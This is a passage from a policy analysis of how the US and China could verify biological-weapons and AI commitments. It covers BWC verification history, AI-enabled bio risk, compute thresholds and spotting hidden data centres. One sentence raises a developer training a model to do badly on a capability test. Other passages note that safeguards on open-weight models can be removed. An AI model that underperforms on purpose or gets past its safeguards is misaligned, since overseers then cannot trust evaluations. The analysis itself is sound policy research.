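The one way around the veto is to ask the UN Secretary-General to send experts to investigate, which any member state can do after an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. This mechanism does not cover secret development or production. China was among 18 states that asked for a review of the mechanism's rules in October 2026, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The rules date from 1989 and could well need updating, but a review would also be an opportunity to limit the Secretary-General's independence.

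### From 21 measures to a draft protocol

In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification as a scientific and technical problem. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures. Some work from a distance, such as declarations, satellite images, trade data and monitoring of scientific publications. Others require access to a site: interviews, inspection of equipment, audits of records, sampling, medical examinations and continuous monitoring by instruments or resident staff. The experts considered how much each measure would reveal, whether it could separate permitted from prohibited work, what it would cost and how it would affect commercial confidentiality.

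They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that combinations could be useful. Suppose a state declares that a plant makes animal vaccine. Satellite images can confirm only that the building exists. Inspectors on site can see whether the equipment suits the stated product, compare purchases with output, and interview staff to check whether their accounts of the work match the records. A sample can show that an undeclared organism has been present, but it can also reveal a company's production strain. Owners therefore tend to dislike most the measures that reveal the most about a plant's purpose.

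Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have created an international organisation with its own inspectors. States would have had to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories and certain production plants, and inspectors would have visited a random selection of the declared sites. These visits were meant to encourage accurate declarations, and the host would have decided how much the visitors saw. The protocol would also have allowed investigations of suspected violations, including at undeclared sites, if an elected council of member states approved.

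### The American rejection of July 2001

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that redrafting would not fix its problems. He argued that the protocol would miss cheaters, because a government with a secret weapons laboratory would leave it off its declaration and routine visits would go only to declared sites. Inspectors could not cover every site with suitable equipment, because there were too many of them around the world.

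He also argued that the protocol would expose American secrets. An enemy that learned which diseases American vaccines and detectors could handle would know which ones to avoid. Drug and biotechnology companies feared losing production methods that had taken years to develop, and the United States had more of these companies than any other country.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Mahley was saying that the protocol allowed too little access to catch significant cheating but demanded more than the United States could safely grant. Stronger inspections would have answered the first objection but made the second worse, so he rejected the whole approach and offered no amendments.

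Defenders of the protocol thought he had set the wrong test, since nobody expected routine visits alone to find a hidden laboratory. Declarations would give intelligence agencies something to compare with their own information. A duty to declare would also make it a violation to leave out a large plant, which could otherwise go unexplained without breaking any rule, and that violation would be a reason to demand an investigation. A state planning to cheat would have to keep its false declaration consistent for years, knowing that inspectors might return.

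On secrecy, the defenders said that the host controlled access and that companies had protected confidential information during trial visits in Britain and other countries. Inspectors were already visiting American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a biologist at the Federation of American Scientists, added that the American negotiators who now called the text too weak had weakened it themselves.

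These replies answer the objection about secrecy better than the one about detection. A host that can refuse inspectors access to any part of a site can protect its secrets, but it can also hide a weapons programme. The case for the protocol therefore depended more on the investigations than on the routine visits, and no one could know how often a council of governments would have approved an investigation of a powerful state. Several other countries also had unresolved objections, so the protocol might have failed even with American support.

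Six weeks later the New York Times reported on three secret American biodefence projects. In one, officials had copied a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how it worked. In another, they had built a small production plant from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. In the third, they planned to make a modified anthrax strain to test a vaccine. The government said all three were defensive, but it had not mentioned them in its annual declarations. American intelligence would hardly have accepted that explanation for the same projects in Iraq. The projects showed what Washington had to protect and how much a country could leave out of its declarations without anyone noticing.

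In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year. Talks on verification then made little progress for two decades.

### What Washington and Beijing accuse each other of

The State Department's April 2025 report, which covers 2024, states that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating the BWC, but does not say this about China today. It finds that China "previously engaged in activities with potential BW applications", including research on toxins for potential military purposes, and that this "raises concerns" about compliance with Article I. The body of the report adds that Chinese military medical institutions did toxin and biotechnology research with potential weapons applications in 2024.

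The report assesses with more confidence that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would mean that the programme continued for some years after China joined the treaty in 1984. China has submitted a declaration every year since 1989 but has never disclosed such a programme, or identified the two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, where the report places its production. The United States says it lacks the information to decide whether China has since eliminated the programme, as Article II requires. After Iraq, it would be unwise to treat that lack of information as proof that weapons remain.

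The wording has also softened. The 2024 edition, as quoted by The Washington Times (2024), said that China "continued to engage" in such activities, "including possible development of toxins for military purposes". The 2025 edition replaced "continued" with "previously" and "possible development" with "research". The treaty mentions development but not research, so the second change makes the charge legally weaker. The 2025 edition does not explain either change.

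Its only sentence on AI says that China "probably is capable" of using publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications, which is also true of many other countries. The sentence does not say that China has done so.

China denies ever having had a biological weapons programme and says it complies fully with the BWC. Its officials make a similar charge against the United States, which they say runs hundreds of biological laboratories abroad. They have demanded explanations about those in Ukraine and about Fort Detrick, the centre of the American army's biodefence research. The United States answers that the foreign laboratories belong to partner governments and that its money helps them detect and contain disease. Each government thus points to real institutions that work on dangerous organisms, and disputes the other's account of why they do so.

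Direct talks have not helped much. According to The Washington Times (2021), China missed a video meeting on these concerns, citing unspecified technical problems, the first time in four years that it had not met American officials on the subject. The Washington Times (2022) reported a second refusal the following year.

China's official position is that negotiations on a legally binding protocol with verification should resume, and that the United States has blocked them since 2001. The claim about the United States is largely accurate. But Beijing risks little by calling for negotiations as long as Washington keeps refusing, and the call does not show how much access China would grant to its military medical institutes. James Lewis, in the CEPA commentary, claims that in past talks on conventional arms China deliberately proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own. He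 is a critic of China and gives no examples, but the way to find out whether China would do the same with biological inspections would be to ask Beijing for a detailed proposal.

### Five days left in Geneva

The 2022 review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its mandate includes "possible legally binding measures" (Arms Control Today, 2024), which reopened a subject closed since 2001. Compliance and verification is one of the group's seven topics, which also include scientific cooperation and the annual declarations. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

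The BWC Working Group missed its December 2025 deadline. The annual meeting that followed lasted one day instead of the planned three because Russia blocked the agenda. Negotiators met again in February and August 2026. On the second day of the August session, the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, said 90.6 per cent of the draft report had provisional agreement, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie. This figure overstates the negotiators' progress because it measures the amount of text agreed, and the hardest disputes can be over a few words. Provisional agreement also lapses if the group does not adopt the whole report.

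The day before, delegations had withdrawn support from passages they had accepted in informal talks, and Meyer had sent everyone home early to think about whether they wanted to be serious. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification. It also proposed deleting a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code for biologists named after a Chinese city. China replied that it had already given up stronger wording. According to Guthrie, Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had objected to the draft's general direction in recent sessions.

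In *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, counted five negotiating days left after August. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists them as 7 to 11 December 2026. The members' annual meeting on 14 to 16 December is then due to set the dates of the next review conference, in 2027.

Adopting the draft would not create inspectors. The main verification proposal in the December 2025 version was another working group, which would develop measures to detect and deter violations. States would still have to negotiate and ratify a protocol, and the previous attempt collapsed after more than six years. If the 2027 conference does not act, the next one is due in 2032.

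### Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". No American president had made a similar offer since the 2001 rejection. Russia called the idea "brilliant" but blocked the agenda in Geneva less than three months later.

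The most detailed account of what came next is The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years. The White House and the State Department published no plan. In December Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The discussion was to begin with the question "What exactly is AI?", according to the event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025).

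DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments complete their annual declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, spot outbreaks early and trace their origin. It could also help companies that make DNA screen their orders. Zanders reports that DiNanno did not raise verification until his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The officials avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep states' confidence in it. When the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper a government had submitted for it came from Iran and concerned attacks on medical facilities.

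So nobody has specified which data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it found something. The Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that AI could analyse verification data faster and on a larger scale than human analysts alone. The data might include declarations, scientific papers, patents, customs records, job advertisements, satellite images and reports of disease. A program could detect that an institute publishes on a dangerous toxin but does not appear in its country's declaration, or that a group of scientists all stopped publishing in the same month. Much of this useful work now goes undone because declarations arrive in different languages and few people read them.

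The program may find undeclared research without being able to determine its purpose. The State Department's complaint about China includes research on marine toxins that the Chinese declarations leave out, a gap that a computer could also have found. But marine toxins have medical uses too (one painkiller, ziconotide, copies the venom of a marine snail), and the published paper would look the same whether its sponsor wanted a drug, an antidote or a poison. Reading more papers would not reveal the purpose if it appears only in an unpublished order. A careful government can also keep secret work out of every source the program reads.

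False alarms would also be a serious problem. Suppose that 5 of 10,000 laboratories do forbidden work, and that a very good system flags 90 per cent of those five and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest. The system would produce about 104 alarms, of which four or five would be correct. An inspectorate could visit a hundred sites to find out which, but the BWC has no inspectorate. The error rates would also be hard to confirm, because there are too few known secret programmes to test the system on, and the records of the Soviet and Iraqi ones are decades old.

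The Chinese government's trust would be even harder to win. If an American company built the system, Chinese officials would want to know what data had shaped its judgments and whether Washington could adjust them. Joint development might help, but each side would then learn what the system fails to detect.

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, Fluegel (2025) agrees in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that AI will not close the verification gap. He still urges diplomats to treat the speech as a political signal and use it quickly. He suggests offering Trump something he might like, such as exporting American AI tools that help poorer countries with biomedical research and with their declarations. This could improve the declarations without requiring any country to accept inspectors.

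Zanders doubts that there was ever a plan to build on, and thinks Trump had no concrete system in mind. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech that also attacked the UN itself. The American delegation has since returned to questioning binding measures and has not described the system, which supports his view. Fluegel had warned in December 2025 that the administration might drop the idea if nobody suggested how to proceed.

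## A state says it has stopped AI work useful for biological weapons

China or the United States could announce that it has stopped all AI work useful for biological weapons, although no known agreement between them contains such a promise. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already forbids both countries to develop biological weapons by any means, so a promise to stop only AI work meant for weapons would repeat an existing commitment. To add anything, the promise would have to cover work that is legal today because its purpose is peaceful, and much of that work is medical.

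### What the state might have stopped

The announcement could mean that the state no longer trains biological AI models. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, and scientists use them to predict how a protein folds or to design a new one. No country with a drug industry would stop training them all. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the research institute Epoch AI, lists 1,196 such models released since September 2024. Nearly half of them design proteins or small molecules, which is the basic work of drug discovery.

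Negotiators would therefore have to single out the dangerous models, perhaps by their training data. The developers of Evo 2, which works with DNA, and of the downloadable version of ESM3, which works with proteins, left out the sequences of certain viruses and other pathogens. To verify a rule requiring all developers to do the same, an inspector would have to see each developer's list of training data and confirm that it was complete. The rule would also hinder public health work, because researchers who track influenza and coronaviruses train models on these sequences.

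The state could also mean that it no longer builds general-purpose models, such as chatbots, without safeguards against biological misuse. An inspector can test for safeguards by asking a model for help that it ought to refuse. But many safeguards are filters around the model, and developers can switch them off. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, compared a Chinese model with American ones whose system-level safeguards the testers had to disable to measure what the models could do. So a test of the public version shows which safeguards apply to customers, but an inspector would still have to find out who can use the version without filters.

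A promise to stop *using* existing models for such work would be harder to check, because there may be no training run to look for. The banned work might take only a few hours on one server in a biology institute. Inspectors would need records of what the scientists asked the model to do, and would then have to judge the scientists' purpose. This kind of use may also matter more now. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that expert users with AI agents can test and refine far more designs than before.

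Classified defensive research, which might include using AI to find out whether a vaccine would still work against an altered virus, is the hardest work for the promise to cover. Each government would have to give the other a list of secret projects, and that list would be as hard to check as the annual BWC declarations. But exempting this research would be the most damaging omission, because a government could then continue a weapons project by labeling it defensive.

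### Training runs that fit in a small room

Analysts usually estimate the compute behind a model with a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of data the model learns from, such as fragments of words or building blocks of a protein. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) applies the rule to a small version of ESM-2, a popular protein model. For 150 million parameters and about a trillion tokens, the rule gives 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in just under a month.

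The largest biological models take far more computation to train. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts its training at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, on 768 Nvidia A100 chips (the generation before the H100) between January and June 2023. The American company EvolutionaryScale reported about 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest version of its model ESM3. The largest Evo 2 model, from the Arc Institute in California, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which by the rule comes to 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

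| Model or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 100 H100s at 40 per cent use |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 150-million-parameter version | 9 × 10²⁰ | 6 hours |
| 2023 US reporting threshold for biological models | 10²³ | 29 days |
| xTrimoPGLM | 6 × 10²³ | 6 months |
| ESM3, largest version | 10²⁴ | 10 months |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 21 months |
| Threshold in California's frontier AI law | 10²⁶ | 79 years |

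A hundred H100s fit into thirteen standard servers, which a university can house in a basement. Most of the signs that reveal a large data centre, discussed in the next section, would be missing. An agreement that limited or inspected only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover even the largest of these biological models, which used 45 times less compute than that. According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs in biology are still about a hundred times smaller than those of frontier models.

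In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered companies to report on general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". The order set no limits on the models, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The biological model that Epoch AI singled out as above the lower threshold, xTrimoPGLM, was Chinese.

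The word "primarily" also left a gap. A general model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP typically learns from around ten trillion tokens. Epoch AI pointed out that its developer could include all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and they would still be a minority of the data, so the lower threshold would not apply. A state could evade an agreement with the same wording by mixing its biological data with enough ordinary text.

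Lowering the threshold further would bring in many harmless projects. At 10²¹ FLOP, it would cover work that one chip can finish in a month, and universities, which produce most of the published biological models, would have to report much of what they do. Epoch AI also thinks that compute is not the main constraint on biological AI, and matters even less for misuse. Good data is scarcer, so inspectors who counted every chip correctly could still miss a laboratory with an unusual dataset.

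### Models that anyone can download

A state may be able to adapt an existing model instead of training its own. About 23 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's survey are open-weight, and about one in five were built from another developer's model. Adapting a finished model to a new task takes far less computing power than retraining it, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025), a review of the field. Even xTrimoPGLM, which took a Chinese team five months and hundreds of chips to train, can be downloaded (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, *xTrimoPGLM*, 2024), so an American laboratory could use it as easily as a Chinese one.

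Safeguards offer limited protection. Only 1.4 per cent of the surveyed models that aren't frontier chatbots have documented safeguards. Leaving dangerous data out of training helps, but Epoch AI notes that users of an open-weight model can recover what the developer left out by training it further. Open-weight chatbots have a similar problem. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a report on tests of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, points out that no company can enforce a safeguard once people have the weights.

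A state could truthfully say it had stopped training and still have every ability it had the day before. Deleting a model file in front of inspectors proves very little compared with what Iraq would have proved by destroying its bombs in front of them, because the state may have another copy, and other copies of an open-weight model certainly exist.

Use of a closed model, which runs on a company's servers, leaves a record. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, on misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts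 to build biological weapons* reports that the company did not name the researchers or their institutions.

Anthropic could see what these users typed but still had trouble telling what they wanted. *Trump-Xi Summit*, a commentary by Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes how the company combined technical signs, such as whether the work involved a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, with the user's country, the institution's standing and any attempt to hide an identity. In one case Claude supplied information because the research was explicitly about attenuation, the weakening of a pathogen, which is also how some vaccines are made. A government trying to hide such work would avoid an American company's servers and run an open-weight model on its own servers.

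### What the work would leave behind, and whether vaccine research leaves the same

Inspectors cannot read intentions, so they have to look for traces that a weapons project leaves and an honest vaccine project doesn't. There are few of these. Goldsmith notes in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that legitimate medical research can mask weapons work, and this is true at nearly every stage.

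**Compute.** Vaccine researchers use the same chips and software as weapons researchers would, for similar lengths of time. The training times collected in *Large Language Models in Bioinformatics* (2025) range from 80 minutes on one A100 for HyenaDNA, a DNA model, to about 150 days on 96 eight-chip machines for xTrimoPGLM. RhoFold+, which predicts the shapes of RNA molecules, took a month on eight A100s. An inspector who sees that an institute owns eight or even a hundred chips therefore learns almost nothing about whether it is doing weapons work. Outsiders often can't estimate the compute used even when developers publicize their models. An earlier Epoch AI dataset had estimates for only 163 of 361 published biological models.

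**Data.** Both kinds of project would start from the same public databases of proteins and genomes. New measurements from an institute's own experiments would help more in telling them apart, because good data is scarce and inspectors could ask why the institute had collected the measurements and where they were. But secrecy about data is not suspicious in itself. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review of developments up to the spring, finds that drug companies increasingly train models on private data and keep the results to themselves.

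**Staff.** Weapons projects and modern vaccine institutes need people who understand both machine learning and dangerous microbes, so inspectors can't tell the two apart from staff lists or CVs. Interviews are more useful because scientists might reveal what they worked on, as Pasechnik and Alibek did after leaving Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization. This requires that inspectors can hold the interviews in private and that the scientists don't fear for their families. A real halt should also move people to other work. If forty scientists have changed jobs and can describe their new projects in detail, that is some evidence that the old project has ended, though a patient state could arrange it.

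A lack of publications is weak evidence of weapons work. Weapons scientists mostly don't publish, unlike academic vaccine researchers, but companies also keep quiet about their research. Silence is particularly hard to interpret after a state announces a halt, because an institute that stops publishing on AI and viruses may have stopped the work or classified it.

Biological designs produced by a computer have to be tested in a laboratory. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) discusses an experiment in which AI models designed new viruses that infect bacteria, and scientists had to make the viruses to find out whether the designs worked. The need for a laboratory helps verification, because buildings, ventilation and waste are easier to inspect than files. But a vaccine team that studies a dangerous virus needs the same high-security rooms, so the rooms alone don't show what the research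 is for. A successful vaccine project later goes on to safety studies, applications to regulators and clinical trials, all of which involve outsiders. Inspectors could ask a suspect institute for records of these steps. Early research, where AI helps most, won't have these records yet.

**DNA orders.** Laboratories commonly buy made-to-order DNA from companies that can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. This screening is voluntary in the United States. A Senate bill introduced in February 2026 would make it compulsory, but according to NTI some analysts fear that comparison with known sequences will miss new ones designed by an AI model. Vaccine researchers also order pieces of dangerous viruses, so an order for such DNA only gives an inspector a reason to ask questions. A state can also make its own DNA without placing an order, whereas a terrorist probably has to buy it.

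As in the DNA example, many proposals for AI and biology rely on a company to control users' access to something dangerous, and a state can do without the company.

### What tests of released models show about the others

Chinese companies release most of their leading models with open weights, so American officials can download and examine them without China's permission. CAISI (2026), the American testing body, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on chips it had rented and judged it about eight months behind the best American models. Judging by DeepSeek's own figures, the gap had appeared to be about two months. CAISI used some tests that are not public, so the comparison also showed why a government should not rely on a developer's results.

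DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly on a hard general science test, but CAISI's report on it includes no test of whether it can help with biological weapons. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British covered only cyberattacks. Such tests are possible. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model made by Meta, describes private evaluations of work related to harmful biological agents and includes Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder for comparison. Meta's model did no better than Qwen3-Coder or two American open models.

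If a test like this shows that a released Chinese model can help with a dangerous task, then Chinese state scientists have at least that much help available. Even if the model can't help, they may have something better, such as a newer model that the company has not released or a version trained further on a military institute's data. If Beijing said that every Chinese model had biological safeguards, the tests could disprove it by finding a single released model without them, but no number of good results would prove it true.

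This source may also disappear, as NTI reports that Alibaba may be moving from open to closed releases to make money. It also gives Beijing much less information than Washington, because the strongest American models are closed. A Chinese tester can use them only through the company's servers with the safeguards on, if at all. Brookings notes that Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access to its Mythos model, and that the US government restricts the later Mythos 5 to approved American users. China would be right to complain if an agreement relied on this kind of testing.

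China tests its own companies' models through CAICT, a state research institute. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the translation newsletter ChinAI, describes a July 2025 test of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated nine of them medium risk. Most of its reported results are anonymous, so a reader can't tell which model had which problem. If CAICT and CAISI exchanged results that named the models, each could verify some of the other's results by testing its own copies of the same open models.

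### How much a clean report should reassure

Suppose the other side's analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that the forbidden work continues, and they watch for a year. If the work continues, they have a 30 per cent chance of finding it. If it has stopped, they have a 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. These figures are invented to illustrate how much finding nothing should lower the analysts' estimate.

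Suppose states made a thousand announcements like this one. In 200 cases the work continues, and the analysts miss it in 140 of them. In the other 800 the state is honest, and the analysts correctly find nothing in 784. The analysts therefore find nothing in 924 cases, and the work continues in 140 of those. A year in which nothing turns up lowers the chance that the work continues only from 20 per cent to about 15. Because the analysts have learned very little, a government that truthfully announced "no evidence of a violation" would still mislead its public.

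With a 90 per cent chance of detection, the analysts would miss only 20 of the 200, and the remaining suspicion would be 20 in 804, or about 2.5 per cent. A cautious government might act on that figure. In principle, repeating the weaker search could achieve the same. Seven clean rounds at 30 per cent would reduce the suspicion to about 2 per cent, but only if each round had an independent chance of finding the work. If the work is in a building that nobody thinks to search, all seven rounds will miss it. An honest state would also have about a 13 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over the seven rounds.

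The 2 per cent false-alarm rate is optimistic, because much vaccine research looks like the forbidden work. At that rate, an alarm raises the probability of a violation from 20 per cent to 79 per cent, which would justify a serious confrontation. If one honest state in five set off an alarm, the probability would rise only to 27 per cent. The analysts could reduce false alarms by ignoring ambiguous signs, but they would also detect fewer real violations.

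The starting level of suspicion matters too, and the two governments may disagree about it for reasons unrelated to biology. Paxton's commentary for NTI draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that suspicion in one area of rivalry spreads to others. China might suspect an American weapons programme because it sees the United States racing for superiority in AI and locking China out. An analyst who starts at 60 per cent and sees the same clean report from the same 30 per cent search ends at 52 per cent, so the report is of little use to her.

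### Whether AI gives a weapons programme much help

A halt is worth verifying closely only if the stopped work would have made a difference, and there is little evidence on that. On a written test of laboratory problem-solving in virology, leading human experts scored 22 per cent on average and recent AI models scored between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. But when researchers gave practical tasks to 153 people with little experience of biology, those with AI models did no better than those with only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it.

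That trial used models from mid-2025, and better ones have come out since. NTI lists two further studies. In one, the group with AI completed more of its laboratory work, but the study was too small to settle the question. The other found that AI helped a lot on tasks done entirely on a computer. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that informed people still disagree about how worried to be.

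All this concerns novices, but a state has experts. The Soviet Union built its biological weapons programme without AI, so stopping AI work would not remove a capability that a government already had, though it might slow the search for new weapons. NTI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic placed their spring 2026 models in similar risk categories, for models that meaningfully help people with some technical background but cannot replace an expert in developing new catastrophic weapons. Nobody seems to have measured in a laboratory how much such a model helps a team of experts. Without that measurement, nobody can say how much forbidden work would be "significant" in Nitze's sense, or how quickly inspectors would have to find it.

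### Is an agreement premature?

In a CEPA commentary, James Lewis writes that governments reach arms control agreements when they share a fear, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis. He writes that China, however, seems to believe it can manage the risks of AI without slowing down. AI might help design a more sophisticated biological weapon, but in his view such weapons would remain unpredictable and likely to infect the attacker. He would rather amend existing agreements than write a new one for AI.

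Lewis sees two forms that a successful agreement could take. One is a political commitment by the presidents of China, Russia and the United States not to use AI research to develop advanced biological weapons. He considers it unlikely because the leaders are busy with other things. That argument is weaker after the summits of 2026, since Trump and Xi have found time for AI more than once. A stronger objection is that the commitment would add nothing to the BWC, though, like the Lima pledge, it might lead officials to explain their programmes to each other.

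The other form is a performance threshold. Lewis's model is the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restricts exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Engineers can calculate both numbers from the missile. He doubts that anyone understands AI well enough to set a limit that would last, and the virology test supports his doubt. A limit set at the experts' score of 22 per cent would already ban models that people use every day. It would also be the wrong limit if a model can outscore the experts on the test and still give a novice no measurable help in the lab. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test, but there is no equivalent way to disguise a missile's range.

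Some specialists in both countries are more hopeful about thresholds. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), the product of an unofficial dialogue, calls for safety standards based on what models can do. Its endorsers include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But it gives no numbers, and experts interviewed by NTI complained that the field has produced many tests without first deciding how much risk is too much. Lewis is right, for now, about thresholds that two rivals could enforce against each other.

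He is less convincing if "premature" means that the two countries have nothing useful to agree on. In February 2026, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) published their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. The statement grew out of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. Its seven recommendations focus on keeping modern biology out of the hands of non-state actors such as terrorists. They include compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers, technical guardrails for AI in biology, and joint work on standards for overseeing dual-use research.

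This kind of cooperation largely avoids the verification problem. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so each has its own reason to screen DNA orders at home, whether or not the other does. Neither has to open a military institute, so the access required, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, is close to zero. Brookings recommends much the same approach for the official dialogue, in which each side would share its methods and neither would trade concessions. In May, Bessent described the plan as a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", which fits this approach well.

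The statement doesn't address a state's claim to have stopped AI work useful for biological weapons. It doesn't cover either government's own research, so a state could carry out all seven recommendations and still run a secret weapons programme. NTI and CACDA also can't commit anyone to the recommendations. The US Congress has not passed the screening bill, so Washington could not yet honour even the most concrete one.

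One of the statement's recommendations could become a ban that inspectors might be able to check. The statement reaffirms that nobody should ever create "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Some scientists fear that natural immune systems could not stop such organisms. A ban would cover the organisms themselves, whatever their maker intended, so an inspector who found one would not need to ask whether it was for a vaccine. The early steps toward making one would still be ambiguous, because chemists have peaceful uses for individual mirror-image molecules.

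## A secret training run in a hidden data centre

If the United States and China each promised to train no AI model above a certain size, either could break the promise in a data centre the other doesn't know about, or in one that already appears on public maps. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat these as separate problems. Inspectors can check a known site for forbidden work, but they can do nothing about a building they don't suspect exists. Misusing a known site would be cheaper, because the chips and power supply are already there, so a hidden site is worth its cost mainly when inspectors are watching the known ones.

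### How much there is to hide

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a site with 100,000 H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts. That is about a sixth of the average power use of the city of San Diego. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29 days on that many chips.

The largest known sites are far bigger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the New Carlisle site, which Amazon and Anthropic share, at about 1,037 MW in November 2026. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824 MW. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024, the record was 100,000 H100-equivalents.

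A hidden site of that size would therefore be small by today's standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if the trend continued. But if an agreement had stopped the large open runs, a secret run on 100,000 chips could be the largest in the world.

The electricity needed for a given amount of computing power is also falling, which makes a data centre easier to hide. Google's site in Omaha has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and draws 237 MW, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and draw 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At 0.44 kilowatts each, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only 44 MW.

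Building a data centre also leaves traces. The Abilene project needs a few thousand construction workers and about two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and will cost $32 billion including equipment. A site an eighth as large would need fewer workers, but it would still be a major building project with suppliers, deliveries and a payroll.

### What satellite images show

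Epoch AI routinely searches for data centres in satellite images. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show when builders clear land and finish roofs. Analysts then buy sharper images and look for cooling equipment, which usually stands on the roof or around the building. They identify its type and count the units and the fans on each. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so analysts can estimate the power from the capacity of the cooling equipment, and then the number of chips from the power.

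That estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn, according to researchers cited by TechSpot. A site that seems to use 130 MW could use as little as 65 MW or as much as 260 MW, enough for 50,000 or 200,000 H100s. Epoch AI has also described its margins of error as "surprisingly narrow", but for estimates that combine the images with building permits and hardware specifications.

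Copies of permits are much easier to get in some places than in others. beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the analysts used land-use maps and gas turbine permits as well as images to study Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. A Chinese analyst can read the same permits, but an American analyst studying China would probably find fewer documents and have to rely more on the fans. The method can still work outside the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia in August 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November report on a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in northern China.

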